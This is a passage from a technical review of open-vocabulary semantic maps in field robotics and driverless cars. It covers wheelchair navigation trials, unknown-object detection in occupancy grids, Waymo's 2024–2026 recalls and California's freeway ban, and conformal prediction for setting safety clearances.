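The off-road systems above only have to assess the ground. In *Open-Set 3D Scene Graphs for Field Robotics*, Samuelson, Slade and Mangelson (2026) tested an open-vocabulary map that also has to find objects. They drove a motorised wheelchair with three cameras and a lidar through two riverside parks, two parts of a marina and a forest campground in autumn and winter, on routes totalling 7.6 km.

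The Terra software attaches CLIP embeddings to lidar points and labels the ground as leaves, road, pavement, gravel, dirt, grass or water. It then builds a network of places along the middle of each stretch of terrain and groups those places into regions. The robot plans its route through this network.

#### Several meanings for one point

A point can collect anywhere from one to more than a thousand embeddings as the robot passes it. Samuelson and colleagues first checked how well they agree. They calculated the distance $d_i$ of each embedding from the point's average, as 1 minus the cosine similarity, and then a score that compares this distance with the typical one:

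$$z_i=0.6745\,\frac{d_i-\text{median}(d)}{\text{MAD}}$$

Here MAD is the median absolute difference between the distances and their median. An embedding counts as an outlier if $|z_i| > 3.5$. For example, if the median distance is 0.10 and the MAD is 0.02, an embedding more than about 0.20 from the average is an outlier.

In all five places, about 30 per cent of points had an outlier ratio above 0.1, meaning more than one in ten of their embeddings were outliers. Most of the maps have around 200,000 points, so this affects about 60,000 points in each. The measure can also fail to detect serious disagreement between embeddings. If half of a point's embeddings come from pictures of a tree and half from pictures of the sky, both groups are about equally far from the average, so neither counts as an outlier.

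The researchers therefore also sorted each point's embeddings into clusters of similar ones. Most points had fewer than ten clusters, but some had as many as 100. One point in a park had 21, including one for pictures of a swing set and another for pictures of dead trees. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how clearly the clusters separate, the five places averaged between 0.46 and 0.50, so the variation was more than random noise around one meaning. But different clusters don't necessarily have different meanings, since the same tree can look quite different from 3 m and from 40 m.

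The main cause is that the segmentation software divides each image differently. A point on the edge of a tree may fall inside the tree's outline in one image and inside a patch of sky in the next.

Averaging such embeddings can hide both objects. Suppose half of a point's embeddings score 0.29 for "swing set" and 0.15 for "dead tree", the other half score the reverse, and the two groups have a similarity of 0.5. The average embedding then scores

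$$\frac{(0.29+0.15)/2}{\sqrt{(1+0.5)/2}}=\frac{0.22}{0.866}\approx 0.254$$

for both phrases. Terra ignores anything below 0.26, so neither search would find the point. For its object searches, Terra instead used the embedding that occurred most often at each point. This keeps one meaning intact and discards the others, which works well if the most common picture was also the right one.

The terrain labels also varied. When the researchers mapped the same nearly empty caravan park four times, the labels at matching places agreed only moderately, partly because dead winter grass looks like dirt. A planner with different costs for grass and dirt could choose a different route after each run, even though the ground had not changed.

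#### Following the map to an object

Samuelson and colleagues then wrote 17 requests for objects that don't move, such as "garbage by the red building". Terra searched for the object first, then used the description of its surroundings to choose between candidates. Its best match was right for 13 requests, and the right object was among its top three for 14. Giving CLIP the full sentence instead produced a correct best match for only 9.

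The 42 field trials covered the 14 requests that Terra had answered correctly, each from three starting points. Terra planned each route as a list of GPS waypoints, and a person drove the wheelchair from one to the next using a satellite view. A trial was a strict success if it ended within 10 m of the object and with the object in a camera's view, and a relaxed success if it met at least one of these conditions. Path efficiency is the length of a roughly direct route, allowing for water, divided by the distance driven in successful trials.

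| Place | Trials | Strict success, % | Relaxed success, % | Path efficiency | Routes over a ledge or into a stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River Park | 15 | 40.0 | 80.0 | 0.68 | 3 |
| Nunns Park | 12 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 0.64 | 7 |
| Marina, part 1 | 6 | 100 | 100 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Marina, part 2 | 9 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 0.60 | 3 |
| All | 42 | 54.8 | 69.1 | 0.66 | 13 |

All 13 failures happened because the route led off a ledge or into a stream too deep for the wheelchair. One of the ledges was several metres high. Terra's network records what kind of ground each place has and how the places connect, but not whether a vehicle can travel between them, so these failures could have happened even if every terrain label was correct.

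The difference between the strict and relaxed rates comes entirely from River Park, where the robot sometimes stopped near an object that was out of view. The garbage can, for example, was just around the corner of the building. A path efficiency of 0.66 means the wheelchair typically drove about one and a half times the direct distance. Some of that extra distance was probably unavoidable, because the direct route avoided water but not other impassable ground.

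The field trials left out three requests that Terra had already failed on, which makes the results look better and explains why no failure in the field came from finding the wrong object. If those requests had added nine failed trials, relaxed success would have been 29 of 51, or 57 per cent, and strict success 23 of 51, or 45 per cent. Of the 22 failures by the relaxed measure, nine would have come from the search and 13 from the route.

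The human driver makes the figures harder to interpret. A person easily steers round a bench or a pedestrian, and GPS showed where the wheelchair was on the map, so the trials excluded most of the mistakes that a robot makes while following a route. An autonomous robot with good sensors might have found a way round some of the ledges, which would have raised the success rate. But the driver also stopped at the ledges, whereas an autonomous robot on the same 13 routes would have had to detect any drop with its own sensors, and missing one could have destroyed it.

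## Tracing map errors into driving decisions

Driverless cars act on their maps at speed, so there is little time to correct a wrong entry. Laboratory tests of semantic occupancy grids measure how well a grid flags unfamiliar objects. Crash investigations and recall filings describe what cars did in situations they handled badly on public roads, but disclose much less about the software.

### How an occupancy grid handles an unfamiliar object

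Many driving systems use a neural network to predict an occupancy grid from camera images. The network labels every cell around the car, including cells that no camera can see, as either free or one of a fixed list of categories. Such a closed-vocabulary network therefore misclassifies the cells of an object outside the list as a known category or as free, as *LOC* (Gao, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates.

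The second error is usually more dangerous, because the planner may drive into a mattress on the road if the network marks the mattress's cells as free.

LOC adds a second output to the network. The class output gives each cell a probability for every known class, as usual. The language output gives it an embedding, which the software compares with phrases such as "a car in a scene" and converts into another set of probabilities. The software then averages the highest probability from each output:

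$$S=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\max_k P_k^{\text{class}}+\max_k P_k^{\text{language}}\right)$$

A cell counts as unknown if $S$ is below a threshold. In a made-up example, a cell in a parked car might get 0.90 from the class output and 0.30 from the language output, for an average of 0.60. A cell in the mattress might get 0.45 for "barrier" from the class output and 0.10 from the language output, for an average of 0.275. With a threshold of 0.4, only the mattress cell counts as unknown.

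But suppose the class output gives a 95 per cent probability that the mattress's cell is free. If "free" counts as one of its classes, the average is at least 0.475 and the mattress stays off the map. So although the rule catches doubtful labels, it does little about an object that the network missed with high confidence.

To test LOC, Gao and colleagues left some nuScenes classes out of the training labels and treated them as unknown. They compared LOC with two simpler methods: MSP, which uses only the highest class probability of an ordinary network, and MCM, which uses how well an embedding matches the names of the known classes. The table gives each method's error rate on one group, known or unknown, when the threshold is set to classify 95 per cent of the other group correctly, so random guessing would score 95.

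| Classes treated as unknown, besides "others" | MSP, % | MCM, % | LOC, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction vehicles | 81.3 | 71.1 | 63.8 |
| Traffic cones, trailers | 80.3 | 71.4 | 62.4 |
| Barriers, buses, trucks | 85.4 | 79.4 | 70.6 |

Researchers define this measure in two ways. An error rate of 64 per cent can mean that the system accepts 64 per cent of unknown cells as familiar when it accepts 95 per cent of known ones, which would make a car unsafe. It can also mean that the system raises false alarms over 64 per cent of known cells when it catches 95 per cent of unknown ones, which would make a car impractical to use.

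LOC did not make the grid worse at known classes, whose mean IoU stayed at about 35 per cent. Scores for individual classes ranged from 79 per cent for the road surface to 19 per cent for traffic cones and 17 per cent for pedestrians. A network can detect pedestrians and still score low on them. The cells in this benchmark are 40 cm wide, so if a pedestrian fills a column one cell across and the network places it one cell to the side, the IoU is 0.

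The test's unknown objects are also easier to handle than unknown objects on a road would be. Cones, buses and excavators were unknown only to the occupancy network, and the image model that supplied the embeddings had almost certainly learned from pictures of all three. The experiment is therefore closer to a test of objects missing from the label list than of objects new to the whole system.

### Inserting unexpected objects into street scenes

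Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction*, built tests with "out-of-distribution" objects, meaning objects unlike those in the training data. They used an image generator to paint objects from 26 categories, such as a bear or a chair, into photographs of real streets. A second model estimated the depth of each pixel, and the researchers corrected its estimates with lidar measurements from the same scene. They then converted the painted pixels into grid cells and traced lines from the camera to work out which cells it could see.

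Three people reviewed more than 30,000 images and kept 500 for testing. They discarded images in which the painted object looked bad or wasn't out of place, such as a wheeled bin beside a pavement. The two resulting test sets, VAA-KITTI and VAA-KITTI-360, are named after the driving datasets they extend. A third, VAA-STU, has real unexpected objects from two lidar recordings.

The painted objects look plausible, but no sensor measured them, so their "true" positions are estimates. The evaluation therefore also included a score that allows for small position errors.

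The OccOoD system gives each cell an anomaly score. For a cell labelled as a car or a person, the score depends on how much the network's outputs differ from the average for that label. For a surface such as road or vegetation, the score depends on how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes. A cell predicted to be empty automatically gets the lowest score.

| Test set | AUROC, %: SGN | OccOoD | Average precision within 1.2 m, %: SGN | OccOoD |
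|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAA-KITTI | 65.4 | 65.5 | 27.1 | 31.8 |
| VAA-KITTI-360 | 45.1 | 47.9 | 45.2 | 46.3 |
| VAA-STU (real objects) | 64.5 | 65.4 | 11.3 | 11.4 |

OccOoD builds on an existing network called SGN. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen cell from an unexpected object scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary cell, so random scoring would give 50 per cent. Both systems had an AUROC below 50 per cent on VAA-KITTI-360. On the real objects, OccOoD's average precision was only 0.07 percentage points higher than SGN's.

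Zhang and colleagues reasonably consider average precision more informative because unexpected objects fill so few cells, but it depends heavily on how much position error is allowed. On VAA-KITTI-360, OccOoD's average precision was 12.8 per cent with a tolerance of 0.8 m and 46.3 per cent with 1.2 m. A 40 cm difference in position can determine whether an object is in the car's lane or beside it.

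On VAA-KITTI, the rule for empty cells raised average precision from 14.9 to 31.8 per cent by removing false alarms in open space, but it also lowered AUROC from 76.6 to 65.5 per cent. This is presumably because some of the empty-looking cells contained objects that the network had missed, and the rule made those impossible to flag.

Even when the network registers an unexpected object, its confidence can be misleading. CGFormer, another network in the comparison, often labelled animals and garbage bags as bicycles or motorcycles with high confidence. In a separate street test, OccOoD's own grid labelled a box on the road as a motorcycle, so a planner that received only the grid would treat the box as a vehicle that could drive away. OccOoD's anomaly score correctly flagged the box.

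### Whether an open vocabulary would help

Zhang and colleagues argue that an open vocabulary doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can foresee which categories to look for. They didn't test this claim, since every network in their tables has a closed vocabulary.

LOC provides some of the missing evidence. When Gao and colleagues removed the class output and relied on the language output, the error rate for unknown construction vehicles rose from 63.8 to 95.8 per cent, about the same as random guessing. They explain that the language output has low confidence in both unknown objects and empty space, because none of its phrases describes either. This makes a cell occupied by an unknown object, such as a mattress, hard to distinguish from an empty one.

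The embeddings were still useful once something else separated filled cells from empty ones. LOC and MCM, which both use them, had lower error rates than MSP in all three experiments. So Zhang and colleagues are right that an open vocabulary is not enough by itself, but they would be wrong to say it contributes nothing.

Identifying an object also matters less for some decisions than for others. A car can steer round a mattress without knowing what it is, but it needs to recognise traffic cones, because it can't tell from their size and weight that a row of them closes a lane.

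### Perceiving, interpreting and deciding

A car can fail to perceive an object at all. It can also perceive the object but misinterpret what it is, what it will do or what it means for traffic. Or it can perceive and interpret the object correctly and still choose the wrong action. A better map helps with perception and often with interpretation, but it can't correct a planner that ranks its options badly.

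An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The car's software had misinterpreted what its sensors detected and responded wrongly. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software then switched several times between labels, including "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", but never settled on "pedestrian". It also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

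Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Without them, it had no movement to extrapolate, and it alternately predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane. The geometric layer contained the information needed to predict the crossing. At a walking pace of 1.4 m/s, a person moves nearly 8 m in 5.6 seconds, and two positions a second apart are enough to show the direction.

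The car detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second to limit reactions to false alarms. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road while looking at a phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. Current systems should not be judged by this software, but testers can still check what happens to an object's predicted path when its label changes.

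### Waymo's recalls

More recent records come from the safety filings of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. US manufacturers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the filings. A robotaxi recall usually means a software update or a limit on where the cars may drive, so they don't go to a garage. The number of vehicles recalled includes every driverless car with the affected software, often the whole fleet, whether or not each car showed the defect.

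Waymo wrote the filings itself, and they are short. The form has a field for the cause of the defect, but Waymo gave no cause there in its filings on chains, floods and work zones. The classification below therefore relies on how Waymo and news reports describe each problem.

| Problem | Did the car perceive it? | Did it interpret it correctly? | Did it decide correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains and gates, 2022–24 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
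| School buses, 2025 | Yes | Yes, at first | No, it set off too early |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Yes | Partly | No, it slowed but didn't stop |
| Ramp closures, April 2026 | Unclear | No | Can't be judged separately |
| Coned-off lanes, May 2026 | Probably saw the cones | Unclear | Unclear |
| Closed lanes, October–November 2026 | Unclear | Apparently not | No |
| Police hand signals, 2026 | Yes, until something hid the officer | Unclear | No |

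#### Chains and gates

Waymo's cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024, without injuring anyone. NHTSA cited seven of these collisions when it asked Waymo for information in May 2024, and Waymo later reported nine more. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes the collisions to how the cars detected or responded to the objects. This explanation could fit any of the three failures.

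A chain is easy to miss. If it is 1 cm thick, it fills only 2.5 per cent of the height of a 40 cm cell, with open road above and below it. A gate is much larger, so a car is more likely to detect it but may misjudge whether it is closed. Separate counts for each kind of barrier would have helped to tell these failures apart, but the filing does not give them.

Waymo installed new software in all 1,212 affected cars between 7 November and 26 December 2024. The last collision was on 11 December, during the rollout, and the filing doesn't include the software version that car was running.

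#### Flood water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross but drove on at reduced speed. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

The car detected the water but evidently hadn't determined whether it was too deep. Slowing down is sensible for many uncertain hazards, such as a possible pothole, because hitting one slowly does less damage. It makes much less sense for deep water, where even a slow car can lose control or float. A planner that averages the penalties for "shallow" and "deep" can make this mistake, as in the earlier example with the stream and the footbridge, although the filing doesn't disclose how Waymo's planner weighs them.

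As an interim measure, Waymo used weather controls and changes to its maps to keep the cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. NHTSA replied that the permanent remedy was still under development and asked for an amended filing.

#### School buses and hand signals

Some Waymo cars also stopped or were stopping for school buses with flashing red lights, then drove on before the lights went off or the stop arm folded back. Waymo describes this behavior in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. A car that stops for a bus has detected it and identified it as something to stop for, so the failure came later. The planner may have treated the stop as complete, or the software may have lost track of the lights.

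The Austin school district reported 19 such incidents, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, and Waymo had updated every car by 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

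The same article describes a November 2026 recall over police officers directing traffic. A Waymo car followed an officer's directions, something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the defect as failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. One plausible explanation is that the software applied the command only while the officer was in view, although an order to stop still applies when a lorry passes between the officer and the car. Waymo completed the update for this recall on 6 November.

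### Closed freeway lanes, before and after the fix

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that were closed for construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the spring events. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Rivers and Wilkins, 2026) describes the autumn events, which led to recall 26E086.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car drives past ramp-closure signs into a planned work zone in Phoenix |
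| 19 April | Five more cars do the same; Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved the cars' response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area; Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates all the cars and resumes freeway driving from 25 June |
| 1 October – 6 November | Eight cars enter closed lanes; Waymo issues another update on 6 November |
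| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes closed off with cones |
| 11 November | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files recall 26E086 |

In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the closure signs. It is unclear from the filing whether they failed to detect the signs or detected them but misinterpreted them.

In the Bay Area, the cars drove between the cones, so they probably detected each cone as an obstacle. On a 55 mph road, the US manual on traffic control recommends placing cones at most 110 feet (34 m) apart along a closed lane, which leaves room for a car to pass through. An occupancy grid could therefore record every cone's exact position and still show a clear route into the work zone. The grid also needs to represent the row of cones as a boundary, which is a relation between the cones.

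Waymo says that in the Bay Area incidents its cars failed to recognise the construction zone (a failure of interpretation), gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway (a failure of decision), or both.

Recognition errors and badly set penalties can be hard to separate, even with full access to the software. Suppose the software assigns a penalty of 20 to braking hard behind slow traffic and 30 to entering a closed lane. If it estimates a 60 per cent probability that the next lane is closed, entering that lane has an expected penalty of $0.6\times 30=18$, so the car moves over. The car would have stayed in its lane if the estimate had been 70 per cent or the penalty for entering a closed lane had been 35, since either change raises the expected penalty to 21. Because either change would have prevented the error, it can't be attributed to recognition or the penalty alone.

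The June update addressed both. It made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, ranked those zones higher among hazards and had the cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also gave the cars better information about planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one.

#### What happened after the update

The incidents resumed three months after every car had the new software, and three more occurred within days after the 6 November update. Wilkins quotes a description of the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, crediting the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) but linking to the recall notice. This wording again combines errors in interpretation and decision. Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy in late November, and its interim remedy was to stop driving on freeways.

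Rivers reports 4,488 recalled vehicles, and Wilkins reports over 4,400. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, which is the number in the June recall, so that report probably repeated the old figure.

Waymo reported 13 incidents over 38 days in the spring and 11 over 40 days in the autumn. The recalled fleet was about 16 per cent larger by then, so the daily rate per recalled car fell by about 30 per cent, but this isn't a reliable measure of whether the update helped. The published accounts don't include freeway mileage for either period or the number of closures the cars handled correctly. The autumn count also starts on 1 October, and it is unclear whether July, August and September had no incidents or the filing doesn't cover them.

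Fifteen of the 24 incidents happened on three days. Human drivers make different mistakes from one another, but Waymo's cars share their software, so a closure that misleads one car is likely to mislead the next. Each of the seven cars on 18 May was a separate danger to road workers, but together they may count as only one example when estimating how many kinds of closure the software gets wrong. Shared software also lets a company stop the whole fleet after the first incident, if it notices in time.

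#### California's freeway ban

The California DMV imposed its ban on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the agency cited cars repeatedly entering active construction zones, including the three that drove into a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In another incident, on Highway 280, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic across the freeway, and Rivers adds that it briefly drove onto the shoulder. The car may well have detected the patrol vehicles correctly but failed to recognize that together they formed a moving roadblock.

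The ban covers Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026) and will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then paused freeway driving in all five areas where it had offered it: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

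Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. The DMV acted anyway, which is defensible because a closed lane may contain people on foot who expect the cones to keep traffic out.

### Comparing the recalls with crash rates

Waymo says that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as Rivers notes. Outside evidence also favours Waymo, although some of it is only partly independent. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million driverless miles and found 88 per cent fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries than for human-driven cars. Insurance claims are a useful check because they don't depend on Waymo's own definition of a serious crash. But the study predates most of Waymo's freeway driving.

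These figures are compatible with the recalls. A car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anything doesn't add to the crash rate, and the 16 collisions with chains and gates don't add to the injury rate because they injured nobody.

Even a complete count of crashes could hide a serious problem in work zones, because they make up such a small part of all driving. Suppose that one mile in a thousand is in a work zone and that human drivers crash equally often everywhere. A robotaxi has 95 per cent fewer crashes than they do on ordinary roads but ten times as many in work zones. Its overall crash rate, as a share of the human rate, is

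$$0.999\times 0.05+0.001\times 10\approx 0.06$$

which is still 94 per cent lower. A city that wants fewer people hurt on its roads has good reason to welcome such a car. A contractor with a crew behind a row of cones has good reason to keep it out, and the overall crash rate wouldn't reveal the danger.

The published recall filings show ways that errors of perception and interpretation can reach a driving decision, but not how often open-vocabulary maps fail in traffic. They do not disclose whether Waymo's cars use such a map, or what labels and confidence values the planner received. Estimating the failure rate would require logs from closures the cars handled correctly as well as from those they entered, with a record of what the map contained each time.

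## Setting safety margins from the map's uncertainty

A robot that can't tell whether a shape is a sofa or a person can leave enough room for a person. If it did this at the slightest doubt, it would hardly move, so the planner needs a rule for when a label is unlikely enough to ignore. The map's label probabilities are rarely calibrated, so they don't provide this rule. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, derives it from the errors the same software made in scenes where the correct labels are known.

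The rule serves a limit on the robot's position. Each category $k$ has a clearance $d_k$, perhaps 1.5 m for a person and nothing extra for a sofa. At every time $t$, the robot's position $x_t$ must satisfy

$$\lVert x_t-q\rVert\ge d_k$$

for every point $q$ on an object of category $k$. A robot that breaks this limit has a semantic collision, even if it touches nothing. The limit depends on the object's true category, but the robot has only the map's estimate.

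### Conformal prediction from 19 homes

Suppose a developer maps 19 homes as a calibration set and has people label everything in them correctly. In each home, the developer finds the cell where the map gave the true label its lowest probability, and subtracts that probability from 1 to get the home's error score. If that cell contained a person and the map gave "person" a probability of 0.30, the home's error score is 0.70.

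The developer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes number

$$k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where $N$ is the number of homes, $\alpha$ is the error rate the developer will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 homes and an error rate of 10 per cent, $k$ is $20\times 0.9=18$. Say the 18th smallest score is 0.85. This value, a quantile of the scores, becomes the threshold.

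In a new home, the software keeps every label with a probability of at least $1-0.85=0.15$. If a cell has probabilities of 0.62 for sofa, 0.20 for person, 0.10 for table and 0.08 for plant, its prediction set contains sofa and person. The planner then gives the cell the clearance required for a person, even though sofa is about three times as probable.

This works because, if the new home is like the other 19, its error score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. In 18 of those places, the score is no higher than the threshold, so every cell's set contains the true label. The chance of this, called coverage, is therefore at least 90 per cent. The map doesn't have to be accurate. A poor map has high error scores, which raise the threshold, so it reaches the same coverage by keeping more labels in each set.

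Conformal prediction requires exchangeability, as *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) notes. This means the new home could be swapped with any of the calibration homes without a detectable change in the statistics. A farmhouse would not meet this condition if the calibration homes were 19 city flats.

A lower target error rate also requires more homes, with at least 9 for 10 per cent, 99 for 1 per cent and 999 for 0.1 per cent. With fewer homes, $k$ is larger than the number of scores, and the only safe choice is to keep every label everywhere.

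The 90 per cent is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. With only 19 homes, about one developer in ten would get a threshold whose true coverage is below 81 per cent. Developers can reduce this risk by picking a somewhat higher score from the list, but this makes the prediction sets larger.

### Covering a whole map

Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps*, apply the method to a robot that builds its map while driving. Their test sites have 1,750 cells of one square metre each. If each cell had 90 per cent coverage separately, about 175 cells per site could lack their true label. Dividing the 10 per cent error rate among the cells would solve this, but would take about 17,500 calibration examples. They instead give each site a single score, the worst error anywhere in it:

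$$s_i=\max_{\text{paths, times, cells}}\big(1-p_t(m_j=k_j)\big)$$

Here $p_t(m_j=k_j)$ is the probability the map assigns to the true label $k_j$ of cell $j$ at time $t$. The maximum runs over times because the robot also acts on its early, poor estimates. It runs over paths because wider margins change the robot's route, which exposes the camera to viewing angles that calibration on the old route may have missed. Since nobody can test every path, the researchers used ten random paths per site.

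As the robot drives, the planner finds the label in each cell's set that requires the largest clearance, adds the width of one cell to that clearance and looks for a path to the goal. If it finds one, the robot moves one step, updates the map and plans again. Otherwise, the robot explores by moving near cells with several possible labels, still keeping the cautious clearances, until new views have shrunk the sets enough to open a path.

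In the simulation, a wheeled robot crossed 70 by 25 m sites, each containing a car, a truck, a person and nine trees. The clearance was 4 m for the person, 2 m for the truck, 1 m for the car and 0.5 m for a tree. The person tended to stand near the trees, where the camera often saw only part of them. There were 50 calibration sites and 61 test sites.

| Planner | Sites where every set held the true label, % | Missions completed with all clearances kept, % | Average path, m | Path spent exploring, % |
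|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely label only | 10.2 | 65.6 | 48.9 | – |
| Map's own percentages, 90% target | 41.7 | 76.7 | 66.1 | 4.7 |
| Conformal sets, 85% target | 86.9 | 95.1 | 69.7 | 11.2 |
| Conformal sets, 90% target | 90.2 | 96.7 | 71.7 | 18.5 |
| Conformal sets, 95% target | 93.4 | 98.4 | 74.7 | 19.0 |

The second planner treated the map's percentages as accurate and kept the most likely labels until their probabilities added up to 90 per cent. Its sets contained all the true labels on fewer than half of the sites. Conformal sets with the same target lengthened the path by another 5.6 m and raised mission success by 20 percentage points. Most of the extra distance came from planning for more than one label rather than from calibrating the sets.

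Most of the other planners' failures involved partly hidden objects. In one failure, the map labelled a person behind a tree as "tree", and the top-label planner recognised the person only after the robot had come too close. The conformal set for the same cell contained "tree", "human" and "free space", so the robot using that set kept its distance from the start.

Missions succeeded more often than the maps did because a missing label does no harm if the robot never goes near that cell, or if another label in the set requires as much clearance. But the sample is small, and two failures in 61 missions are consistent with a true success rate from about 89 to 99.6 per cent.

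### Testing the assumptions

Sundarsingh and colleagues also tested their method at new sites that differed from the calibration sites. They varied the number of trees from one to ten, placed them at random and changed the light from midday to dawn or dusk. With a 90 per cent target, the share of sites with complete label sets fell from 90 to 80 per cent, and mission success fell from 97 to 93 per cent. Changing the trees had a larger effect than changing the light. The change was mild, since the simulator and categories stayed the same, but the method would not have alerted the robot to the lower coverage.

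A test with a real robot used calibration data from the simulator, so the guarantee did not strictly apply. One run had a target of 99 per cent, but fifty calibration sites are too few to support that figure even in the simulator.

The method assumes that the robot's estimated position and heading are exact. A heading error of one degree shifts an object that is 10 m away by 17 cm in the map. The extra metre of margin covers that error here, but a household map with 5 cm cells would add only 5 cm.

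It also treats any cell within range as free if the sensor detects nothing there, so a thin chain, or a glass door that the camera sees through, gets no label set that could make the robot cautious. The proof also requires a sensor that sees in all directions. The simulated robot had only a single forward camera with a 90-degree view, but the researchers observed no failures from its blind spots.

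The label list was fixed at person, car, truck, tree and free space, so no set of labels drawn from it can include the correct one for a dog. The dog might get a person's clearance by luck, or no clearance at all. The clearances are also reliable only if objects stay still. A person walking at 1.4 m/s crosses a 4 m margin in under three seconds, so a clearance that was correct at the last measurement may soon be too small.

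Finally, the proof assumes that exploration eventually succeeds. If a wall permanently hides the doubtful cells, the robot could explore forever. The researchers suggest lowering the target to the highest rate at which a path exists. That would get the robot moving but weaken the guarantee where the map is most doubtful. A household robot would do better to ask a person for help.

### Whether the worst case makes the sets too large

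Because the score is a maximum, a single cell that gives the true label a low probability sets the score for the whole site. Suppose that on most calibration sites, somebody half hidden by a tree gets a probability of 0.03 for "person" in one early frame. The threshold becomes 0.97, and any cell with at least 0.03 for "person" gets a 4 m margin, wherever it is. If the worst probabilities are close to zero, every set contains every label and the robot keeps 4 m away from everything.

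The simulated sites didn't reach that point, since the robot completed nearly all its missions. But a more thorough calibration finds worse errors. The average route was 63.7 m with one calibration path per site, 71.7 m with ten and 76.7 m with 20. The robot spent 6 per cent of the route exploring with one path and 19 per cent with ten. With 20, every mission succeeded. The proof requires all possible paths, so a calibration that fully met that requirement would presumably make routes longer still.

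An open site also has room for detours, which a home often lacks. A robot 50 cm wide has 15 cm to spare on each side of an 80 cm doorway. If a cell beside the door might contain something that needs 20 cm of clearance, the software treats the doorway as closed, and the robot can't reach the rooms behind it. A less demanding score could consider only the cells the robot might soon touch, as a newer system does.

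### Adding labels while the robot moves

*CoSMO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calibrates for the cells within 0.6 m of the robot and lets the label list grow during the trip.

Adding labels to the list causes problems for sets based on percentages. Suppose a cell gets 60 per cent for "sofa" and 40 for "table", and the list then gains three labels that match about as well as "table". The sofa's share falls to $60/220$, or 27 per cent, although neither the sofa nor its picture has changed. Its error score rises from 0.40 to 0.73, so the old threshold is no longer valid. In the researchers' test, a fixed threshold's coverage fell from 100 per cent to 0 as the list grew from one label to four.

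CoSMO measures the distance between a cell's image embedding and a label's embedding instead of using percentages, so the result doesn't depend on the other labels in the list. A cell's set contains every known label whose distance is at most the current threshold $Q_t$, which settled near 0.257 in the tests. Suppose a cell's distances are 0.22 to "cabinet", 0.25 to "table" and 0.31 to "shower". Its set would contain the first two labels, and the planner would apply the table's clearance of 50 cm, not the cabinet's 40 cm.

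#### The online update

An "expert", which can be a larger model in the cloud or a person, labels the cells around the robot and states their clearances. The answers arrive $\tau$ steps late. Any new label goes into a dictionary together with its clearance. The software also uses the answers to check itself. It finds $S$, the largest distance between any of those cells and its true label, and records an error ($\text{err}_t=1$) if $S$ exceeds the current threshold. Then it adjusts a running error rate:

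$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

The new threshold is the $1-\alpha_{t+1}$ quantile of past scores. With the paper's target $\alpha$ of 0.1 and step size $\gamma$ of 0.05, each success raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.005, which makes the sets slightly smaller, and each error lowers it by 0.045, which makes them larger. These changes to $\alpha_t$ cancel out when there are nine successes for every error.

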